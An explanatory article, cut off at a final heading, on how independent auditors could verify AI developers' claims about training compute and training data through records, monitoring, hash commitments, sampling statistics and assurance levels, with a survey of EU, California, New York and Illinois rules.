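# Auditing AI training runs and compute use through records, monitoring and independent observers

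## What a process-based audit checks, and why the finished model is not enough

A process-based audit is an independent check of how someone did something, rather than a test of the finished product. The auditor relies on records, monitoring data and observers. In artificial intelligence, the process is usually the training of a model, and the developer being audited is the company that trained the model and makes claims about how it did so. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes external audits that examine datasets, technical documentation and system logs, and may include interviews with the people involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of the leading developers should also see training processes and the allocation of computing power, because tests of a model in isolation cannot settle every claim about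 safety.

Suppose a developer says that it used less than 10^26 FLOP to train a model and never trained it on user chats. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, and 10^26 of them is a threshold in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made similar claims in 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. In September a researcher in Copenhagen, whose team had shared unpublished work with Claude, said that a discovery Anthropic credited to Claude matched that work. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", as reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make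 a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

### What tests of the finished model can settle

A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The file does not record how many operations produced it. Estimating that requires both the number of weights and the amount of text the developer ran through the model, and the size of the file does not depend on the amount of text. For example, OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), was trained on 4 trillion tokens (word fragments) in a first stage and 50 billion in a second, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The model has exactly as many weights after the second stage as before it.

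A model's capability is also a poor guide to how much computation went into training it. McCandlish said that outsiders commonly overestimate the computation behind Claude, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. A developer can also have a large model write the training text for a smaller one, and the smaller model's weights don't record that computation. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* lists this among the kinds of computation that rules on computing power often leave uncounted.

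Outsiders do have a test for the second half of the statement, which concerns data. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and training on a document tends to raise that document's probability. Membership inference is the attempt to judge from these probabilities whether a document was in the training data. Banaei and colleagues measured how well it works under more favorable conditions than any auditor will have. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in a repeat of OLMo 2 1B's second training stage. They compared the result with AI2's own run, which otherwise used the same data in the same order.

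Even with the twin, the basic test caught only 3.8 percent of the documents the model had trained on once, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of those it had not. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4 percent, and tests without a comparison model did little better than guessing. If an auditor ran the basic test on 10,000 chats, and the developer had trained once on 1,000 of them, the test would correctly flag 38 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, so most flags would be false. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar ones. This rise was almost twice the extra rise from insertion itself. Similarly, a user's chat might become more probable to a model whose developer had trained it only on invented conversations.

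Repetition makes documents easier to detect, and the test identified most of them once they had been included in training somewhere between four and eight times. Pooling documents also helps. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection as a whole had been in the training data. But this requires comparable documents known to be absent from that data, and a second model close to the first. A model retrained on the same data in another order did nearly as well as the twin, needing 14 pairs, while a checkpoint from before that stage of training needed 87. The developer of a commercial model holds the recipe, the data and the old checkpoints, so the strongest test of the finished model already depends on access to the training process. All of these results come from one small model and one stage of training, and they may not carry over to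 the largest models. A test of the finished model cannot establish a claim such as "we never trained on user chats", though these results suggest it can sometimes refute one.

### A training run and the traces it leaves

A training run is the computation that sets the weights, usually starting from random numbers. Chips in a data centre take a batch of text, use the current weights to predict each next token, measure the error (the loss), and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it, then repeat with the next batch. AI2's second stage consisted of 23,852 such updates, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens. Every 1,000 updates, the software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training state from which the run can resume after a fault. A number called the seed fixed the order of the data, so Banaei and colleagues could work out long afterwards which chunk went in at which position.

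This first long phase is pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The run generates much of this phase's training data as it proceeds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so an auditor with a perfect pretraining log still knows nothing about the later phase. That gap mattered less when European legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Pretraining then took 90 to 99 percent of all training computation, according to Epoch AI, but developers have since come to rely much more on the training that follows it. Readers of Anthropic's figure had to ask which phases it covered, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays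 the answer that it includes reinforcement learning.

| Stage | What happens | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Staff collect, buy and filter text | Records of origin, filter rules, volumes discarded, purchase contracts |
| Setting up | Engineers fix the code, settings, seed and chips | Version history, configuration files, list of software versions |
| Pretraining | Chips adjust the weights batch by batch | Loss log, checkpoints, start and end times, electricity use |
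| Reinforcement learning and other later training | The model generates attempts and a grader scores them | Task sets, generated text, scores, further checkpoints |
| Release | Managers approve one version | Fingerprint of the model file, minutes of the decision |

Much of this list appears in two proposals. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts, from dataset versions to chip type, that a developer can record about a run and tie to the exact model file. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds filtering logs and unredacted minutes of board discussions.

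### Records, monitoring systems and observers

An auditor can get at these traces in three ways: through records that the developer must keep, monitoring systems that record independently of the developer's staff, and observers who can inspect and ask questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists four routes: human-led audits, software trails that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms, and protection for whistleblowers. Its list is much the same as this one, because visiting auditors and employees who speak up are both observers.

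Records contain the most detail, and only they can show an auditor that a particular dataset entered a particular run at update 14,000. But the developer's own staff write the records, or the software that generates them, so the auditor depends on the staff to be honest and to keep the files. Verma and colleagues report that many AI developers regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, especially documentation of how training data is created and processed.

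Monitoring systems don't rely on the developer's staff, but they lose most of the detail. The UN board describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors, which would report how much energy the chips draw and how they communicate. A power meter could show that ten thousand chips ran at full power for six weeks when the developer had reported three, but not what they were computing or whether the training text contained user chats. A developer can also avoid monitoring by renting chips in a building or country where nobody has installed a meter.

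Observers can ask why a run restarted or what is in an oddly named folder, and can follow up when an answer does not fit. They depend on access, on the candour of the people they question, and on their freedom to report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent part of autumn 2026 assessing how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with unusually deep access. METR could publish its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The contract let METR disclose this. Otherwise, readers could not have known how much of the support was missing. Since September, Anthropic has also planned to embed outside evaluators with access like that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace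 of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The instruments are more useful together because each can reveal false information in another. An engineer can shorten a log, but then it won't match the meter readings. Assurance levels, the grades of confidence that an audit can offer, are meant to express how much an auditor still has to take on trust after such comparisons.

### What a hash commitment proves

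To use records as evidence, the auditor needs to know that nobody edited them after the fact. A hash commitment lets the auditor check this without the developer having to hand over the records in advance. The developer runs each file through a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, then gives the auditor the fingerprint and keeps the file.

In a toy version, a log gives the chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) on three days as 410, 395 and 402. The rule is to start with the first entry, then for each later entry multiply the running value by 31, add the entry, and keep the remainder after division by 9,973. The second day gives 410 × 31 + 395 = 13,105, remainder 3,132. The third gives 3,132 × 31 + 402 = 97,494, remainder 7,737. The developer lodges 7,737. A year later, it produces a log that gives 295 for the second day. The auditor applies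 the same rule, gets 4,637, and knows that this log differs from the original.

A cheat could beat the toy rule by adjusting another entry until the remainder came out right. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce far longer fingerprints, and no one knows a practical way to find a second file that matches. Developers also mix a long secret random number into the file so that an auditor can't discover a short log by trying likely ones. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform for small models that records hashes during training, so that anyone who later receives the files can compare them with the recorded hashes.

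A match proves that the file has not changed since the developer lodged the fingerprint, but not that the file was accurate when it was written. If the chips ran for a total of 900 hours on the second day and an engineer entered 395, the false log will still match its fingerprint. Lodging the fingerprint early does make this kind of lie somewhat harder to get away with, because the developer has to invent the false entry before knowing which meter readings, invoices or interviews the auditor will compare it with. A match also provides no evidence about a second log that the developer never lodged.

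### Accuracy, completeness and "never"

A developer that reports using less than 10^26 FLOP is making two claims. One is about accuracy, that the figure it reported for a run, such as 8 × 10^25 FLOP, is true. The other is about completeness, that no other run or later stage belongs in the total. The missing second log concerns completeness. A developer that wants to stay under a threshold has more to gain from leaving out a run or stage than from reporting a wrong number.

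An auditor tests a report's accuracy by checking the evidence behind its entries. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from a list compiled independently of the report, such as every chip in the data centre or every electricity bill, and look for anything that should be in the report but is missing. Without such a list, even a careful audit of the reported entries cannot show whether others were left out.

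It is also easier to verify that something was done than that it was never done. "We ran a filter to remove user chats" describes one event, and the filter's log, with its rules and the volume it discarded, is strong evidence for it. "We never trained on user chats" covers every dataset in every stage. One counterexample would disprove it, but finding none in a sample only makes it more likely to be true. Suppose 24 of the 23,852 updates in a stage like AI2's contained user chats. An auditor who reads the data of 100 randomly chosen updates has a 90 percent chance of missing all 24, and would have to read about 2,800 to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

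Some technical checks share this weakness. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) discusses earlier statistical methods that look for the temporary marks each batch leaves on the weights, and so confirm that the declared data was used in roughly the declared order. These methods can miss undeclared data, because the marks of the declared data are still present. The paper's own method records every update in a chain of hashes to which the trainer can only add, and steps are occasionally re-run to catch false entries. Once the list of updates is closed, a verifier can test a claim that a given sample was never used by checking whether it is in the chain. In tests on models of up to about 2 billion parameters (weights), the recording made training take at most 1.19 times as long. Full cryptographic proofs would require less trust, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) judges them substantially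 harder to produce for training than for a single model output, because training is long, often randomised, and orders of magnitude more complex.

The chain has limits. The verifier must know the starting weights and trust that the trainer cannot forge the sealed program that signs the entries. The chain also covers only one run. A developer could train a helper model on user chats, have it write a million conversations, and train the audited model on those. Every entry in the chain would be correct, and no user's chat would appear in it. Whether the claim "never trained on user chats" would then be false depends on how the developer and the auditor had defined it.

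## Stating the claim to be tested and the confidence required

Before gathering evidence, the auditor and the developer have to agree in writing on what the claim means and how sure the auditor must be of the answer. AI has no settled rules for this. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six AI companies pledged in September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that outside evaluators still lack a uniform set of rules. By then, California's governor had asked experts whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

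Auditors can borrow from accountancy in the meantime. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is a general standard for checking claims about anything other than past financial results, such as whether a company complied with a law. It remains current, though for work that begins on or after 15 December 2026, IAASB (2026) makes narrow changes on the use of outside experts.

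### From a promise to a list of tests

Anthropic's reply to the Copenhagen researcher Mario Rodríguez Mestre shows that a promise can leave a lot open. The company denied training Claude on user transcripts and said that its molecular biology team had no access to them, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian news report. Mestre had worked with Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of a dissertation and of a manuscript about the disputed enzymes. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used this material.

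An auditor could not test the reply as worded. "Claude" is a family of models, and "transcript" may or may not cover an uploaded file or a model's paraphrase of a chat. A developer that trains on public web pages will probably pick up some chats that users posted there, so the promise, read literally, could be false for a reason that hardly anyone cares about.

The IAASB requires audit criteria to be reliable enough for different auditors to reach reasonably consistent results, and it does not accept vague descriptions as criteria. One way to test draft criteria is to give two auditors the same borderline file, such as a set of exercises that a model wrote after reading chats, and see whether they classify it the same way.

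This example uses the facts of the Mestre dispute to show how an auditor might settle the terms for an imaginary Model M. The data register is the developer's list of every file used in training and its origin.

| Term | Decision for Model M |
|---|---|
| Subject | Every training stage of Model M, and of any helper model that wrote training text for it |
| Period | 1 September 2023 to the day of release |
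| Unit | One file in the data register |
| Threshold | Zero files containing text that users typed or uploaded, or a model's paraphrase of it |
| Exclusions | Chats that users donated for training or posted publicly; test chats written by staff |
| Materiality | False entries for 1 percent of files, or any passage from Mestre's drafts |

The period goes back to 2023 because a developer can store a chat for years before training on it. The threshold is the limit stated in the claim, which is zero here and 10^26 FLOP in a claim about compute. Materiality is the size of error the auditor designs the tests to find. A register entry is false if it gives an innocent origin for a file that contains user text.

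The auditor can now draw up the tests:

1. Compare the number of tokens in the register with the number in the training logs. A surplus in the logs suggests that the developer trained on files missing from the register.
2. List the training runs and stages from records of chip use, and match each one to files in the register.
3. Open a random sample of the files and look for user text.
4. Search all the training data for distinctive sentences from Mestre's drafts, including close paraphrases.
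5. Start from the store of user chats, find every person and program that read it during the period, and follow any copies.
6. Ask the engineers who prepared the data, separately, which helper models they used and what those models had read.

Starting from the chat store tests completeness. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives a similar example from ordinary accounts. To look for sales that a company never recorded, an auditor samples the shipping documents, because the missing sales will not be in the sales ledger.

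The promise about the biology team needs its own claim and tests. "No access" could mean that team members lack permission to open the chats, or that none of them has ever seen one. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes 950 AI agents that searched for the enzymes. If an agent could read chats that its human supervisors could not, a list of staff permissions would not show this. The auditor would have to check both permissions and access logs, and include the agents' accounts.

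A developer can also narrow a claim so that it passes easily. If Model M is a small product and most users talk to a larger model, a clean finding about M may be true but of little use. The IAASB asks auditors examining one part of an activity to consider whether a report on that part meets readers' needs, and whether the organisation is leaving more significant parts unreported.

### How large an error matters

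The IAASB defines an error or omission as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the auditor's intended readers, so materiality depends on who those readers are. A business deciding whether to trust the developer with its chats may care about a pattern of misuse, and an auditor might set the limit for that reader at 1 percent of files. A biologist who wants to know whether Claude could have learned of the enzymes from Mestre cares about a single manuscript. Auditors ordinarily consider a specific reader's needs only if they designed the audit for that reader, so the developer and auditor have to name the manuscript in the audit's terms. The auditor can then give separate conclusions on the misuse and the manuscript.

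Whether an error in a reported compute figure is material depends heavily on how close the figure is to the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a developer that reports 8 × 10^25 could have understated its total by almost 2 × 10^25, a quarter of the reported figure, and still be below it. At a reported 9.9 × 10^25, an understatement of about 1 percent would put the developer over. Small omissions also add up, so auditors often look for errors smaller than the material amount. For example, a hundred unreported runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP each would use up the first developer's entire margin.

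The PCAOB advises auditors to individually examine any item that could exceed the tolerable error by itself, and to sample only from the rest. For compute, that means checking every large run. Intent can also matter, because an engineer who deliberately omits a small run gives the auditor more reason to doubt the other records than one who makes an arithmetic error.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

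The IAASB defines two levels of confidence, reasonable assurance and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of clearing a materially false claim to an acceptably low level. The auditor then gives a positive conclusion that, in their opinion, the developer's claim about Model M is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The auditor then gives a negative conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention" that causes them to believe the claim is materially wrong.

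An auditor giving limited assurance may rely mostly on asking staff questions and comparing totals, and may settle an odd result by considering the staff's explanation. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also examine the design of the developer's relevant controls, such as a filter that removes chats, and confirm that they are in place by doing more than asking the people who run them. Comparisons of totals must also be precise enough to reveal a material error, while a trend in the expected direction can be enough for limited assurance.

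Readers can easily read too much into the negative wording, because an auditor could write it after three months of searching or after three days. The IAASB therefore requires every limited assurance report to summarize the work performed and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance would have been. Even so, limited assurance can range widely, from slightly more than a trivial addition to the reader's confidence to just short of reasonable assurance.

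The size of error that counts as material is the same at both levels of assurance, but auditors are more likely to miss such an error at the lower level. If false entries for 1 percent of files would change readers' decisions, then 1 percent is material at either level. Neither level gives certainty, because auditors test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. They also find it harder to give assurance about a period than about a single moment, so three years of training data is difficult to audit.

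### The audit risk model

Accountants use a simple model to decide how strong their tests must be. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines its parts. Inherent risk is how prone a claim is to material error before anyone applies controls. Control risk is the risk that the developer's own controls fail to prevent such an error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's tests miss an error that is there. For planning, auditors can treat these as probabilities and multiply them:

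audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor will accept an overall risk of 5 percent. Knowing little about the developer, the auditor sets inherent risk to 1, as if a material error were certain to arise without controls. The auditor judges that the developer's filters and reviews would stop about half of such errors, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 0.10, so the tests must have at least a 90 percent chance of finding a material error. If the auditor does not rely on the controls, control risk rises to 1 and the tests need at least a 95 percent chance.

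The PCAOB also splits detection risk between comparisons of totals and detailed tests. If comparing token counts for Model M would miss a material error 30 percent of the time, the detailed tests can miss up to 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or one third, of the material errors that the comparison misses.

Accountants don't treat these figures as measurements. The PCAOB presents the model as a planning aid that omits some factors, and the IAASB treats risk assessment as a matter of judgement. An auditor of AI training has little history from which to estimate how often a developer's data filters fail. Multiplying the risks also requires the failures to be independent. A filter may stop an engineer from loading chats by mistake, but a manager who wants them in the training data can have someone both switch off the filter and alter the token counts. It is safer to set control risk to 1 when the people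 who run a control would gain from the error.

### How many records to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the entries in the register is false. A randomly chosen entry is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent choices are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

When *f* is 5 percent, 59 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.95^59, or 95.2 percent, while 58 checks fall just short of 95 percent. For any small *f*, the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly 3 divided by *f*.

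| Share of false records | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

For Model M, where the material share is 1 percent, an auditor who assumes the controls stop half of all errors needs 230 checks instead of 299. If the controls actually stop nothing, the overall risk is 10 percent rather than 5. It seems worth doing the extra 69 checks to avoid guessing how well the controls work.

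The auditor needs roughly 299 checks whether the register lists 20,000 files or 20 million. In a small register, an auditor who never draws the same file twice needs slightly fewer checks than the formula gives. In the earlier example of 24 tainted updates, that means about 2,800 checks instead of 2,976. But sampling is impractical for finding Mestre's manuscript if it is in only one file, because the auditor would have to open 95 percent of the register to have a 95 percent chance of including that file. The test list therefore includes a text search for the manuscript.

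These numbers apply when no check finds a failure. In a similar example from the PCAOB, an auditor who can tolerate a 5 percent failure rate may accept the result if a sample of 60 items contains no failures. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 percent is too high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures about 42 percent of the time, so finding two is weak evidence that the rate is acceptable.

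The formula holds only if the files are chosen at random and the developer has no control over the choice. A dishonest developer would try to break these conditions. IAASB warns that discussing detailed tests with the audited organisation can make the tests too predictable. An auditor can also break the conditions by sampling in a convenient way. If an auditor picks 30 folders at random and opens ten files in each, they open 300 files, but they have only a 26 percent chance of finding any chats if all the chats are in 1 percent of the folders.

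The developer also has to commit to the records before learning which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it can alter the 299 chosen files so that they pass and leave the others alone. The developer should first lodge a hash commitment to the register and the files. The auditor then draws the sample, and the developer hands over the chosen files. If the developer says that some are missing, the auditor should normally count them as false, as the PCAOB advises for tests of controls.

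Finally, the auditor must be able to recognise a false record. If a reader notices disguised user text only half the time, the auditor needs 598 checks to find a 1 percent share of false entries, as many as a perfect reader would need for a 0.5 percent share. If the developer has had a model rewrite the chats so thoroughly that nobody can tell, even opening every file will not help. A separate calculation is needed to work out how much a clean sample should raise belief in the claim, and it also depends on how likely the claim was to begin with.

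### What the auditor takes on trust

Even reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000 involves some trust, because the IAASB allows auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. Auditors can find mistakes and carelessness at the lower levels, while the higher levels are meant to expose deliberate deception.

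| Level | Access | Taken on trust | Example of a conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of querying several versions of a model; some internal documents; the developer's written statements about training | Most of what the developer says | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
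| 2, moderate | Months of partial access to a model's internals; samples of training logs and data; compute allocation records; staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the developer's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| 3, high | Several years of full access to models, training data, detailed logs and relevant staff; compute accounting | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The developer made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
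| 4, very high | Continuous access by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs throughout; unannounced inspections; tests of the hardware | Nobody has an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | The developer kept to agreed limits on further training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

"Limited" means something different here than it does in accountancy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count level 1 work as an audit.

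In January 2026 they put the best current practice at level 1 and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and suggested early and late 2027 as possible dates if substantial investment began soon. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

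For Model M, a level 1 auditor would have little evidence beyond the developer's written statements. A level 2 auditor could open sampled files but would have to trust that the register was complete, because audits at that level cannot reliably detect undisclosed training runs or long-running concealment. This auditor could report that 299 randomly chosen files contained no user text. The auditor would need level 3 to say that the developer never trained the model or its helper models on user chats. Compute accounting at that level can reveal large hidden runs, but it might still miss a small helper model.

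A developer that can offer only level 2 access should narrow its claim to the files in the register before the audit begins. IAASB does not allow an auditor who has promised reasonable assurance to switch to limited assurance because the evidence fell short. The auditor must instead qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

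## The records that current rules and agreements require

An auditor can only examine records that still exist, and a developer with no duty to keep them may delete them or never create them. As of December 2026, the main rules in Europe and the United States require developers to write reports about their models, but none of the rules in force requires a developer to let an outside auditor check how it trained a model. Illinois has passed the first state law to require yearly outside audits, but the audits don't start until 2028.

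| Rule | In force | Applies to | Duty to be audited | Who can act on a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | No, but the European Commission can inspect | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | No | Attorney General |
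| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | No | Attorney General |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | From January 2027, in stages | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Yearly, from January 2028 | Attorney General |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Six companies | Promised, with an auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No agency named |

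### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to requiring the records that an auditor wants. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the training methods and main design choices, where the data came from and how the developer filtered it, the computation used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy use. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

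These are all reporting requirements. The documentation might give a total of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a training time of 70 days, but the Act does not require the developer to keep the logs behind those figures. An auditor who received only the documentation would have no evidence to check them against.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, though it may argue that its model is an exception. Developers plan large runs in advance, so this duty can begin before training does, which makes the planned compute worth recording. Commission guidelines explain how to estimate cumulative training compute. Developers in this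 class must also test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents.

Under Article 91, the Commission, through its AI Office, may demand any information beyond the standard documentation that it needs to judge whether a developer complies. This could include scheduler logs or data records. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including source code. The Commission chooses when to use these powers, so some developers may never be inspected.

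Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe as much as €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers to a request for information, so a developer can be liable for leaving out a training run as well as for misstating one.

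The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to keep their model documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market. The Act requires the European representative of a developer based outside the EU to keep a copy for the authorities for the same period. For models with systemic risk, signatories also agree to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. These evaluators test the model's behaviour and safeguards, which they can do without seeing the training logs.

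### California and New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now copies much of California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its whole text with that of SB 53, then accepted a compromise. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

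California and New York use the same wording to define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI policy, and in S. 8828, the New York State Senate's amending bill. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A developer that releases such a model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

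Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. They must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks of using their models internally.

Developers do not have to state the amount of training compute in any of these documents, even though compute determines whether the law covers a model. A developer that counts 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a new model does not have to publish a transparency report about it or show anyone the count. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below the threshold. A state official who doubted such a count would have no filed figure to compare with other evidence. California's legislators seem to have recognized part of this problem. From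 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which models and developers they cover.

The definition counts the later changes a developer makes to a model, but does not mention the computation that the helper models described earlier use to write its training text. Developers may therefore also be able to leave that computation out. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, but MultiState notes that the final version does not.

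Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. These bans probably don't cover a false claim that a developer never trained on user chats, because that claim concerns privacy rather than catastrophic risk. They might not cover a false compute figure either. But if the true figure were above 10^26 FLOP, a large developer that released the model without a transparency report would still have broken the law.

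California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty clauses in both laws name only large developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller developer would face for lying.

New York's version is stricter in a few places. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while a California framework need only describe the developer's approach. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years, and can owe $1,000 for each day they leave false information in it uncorrected. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services will run the law and can add reporting requirements by regulation.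 It could probably use this power to ask for compute figures without a new law.

Neither law requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires one when a developer first becomes large enough, but the amended text contains no such duty. The RAISE bill as introduced required large developers to hire outside auditors and report every year, but lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill. A large developer must still describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risk. Breaking its own framework is against the law, so if the framework promises a yearly outside audit, the Attorney General can enforce that promise.

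The duty to keep records is narrow in both states. A developer may redact trade secrets and other sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither law states when the five years begin. The duty doesn't cover scheduler logs, data records or checkpoints, or anything the developer left out of a document before redacting it.

California and New York both exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, so an auditor can't get them from the state and has to ask the developer for copies.

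SB 53 gives some protection to people who might reveal a hidden run. A developer may not retaliate against staff whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer who assigns chips to jobs may know more about unreported training, but is probably not in this group and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers cut a similar section from New York's RAISE bill. The sponsor's office believed the state's labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

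### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois's governor signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the act with the laws of California and New York and with parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally leave developers to assess and disclose their own risk management. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the act's thresholds as 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, the same as California's.

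The audits will test whether a large developer complies with its safety framework. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the full reports will go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, while the public will get redacted summaries. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the law as also setting rules on the auditor's access and on keeping the results. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin.

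TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the law would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgements. How subjective they are will depend largely on the developer, which writes the framework it is audited against and has a reason to keep it vague if it wants an easy audit. If the framework doesn't cover compute or the origin of training data, the audit may never examine them.

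### The federal reporting duty that Trump revoked

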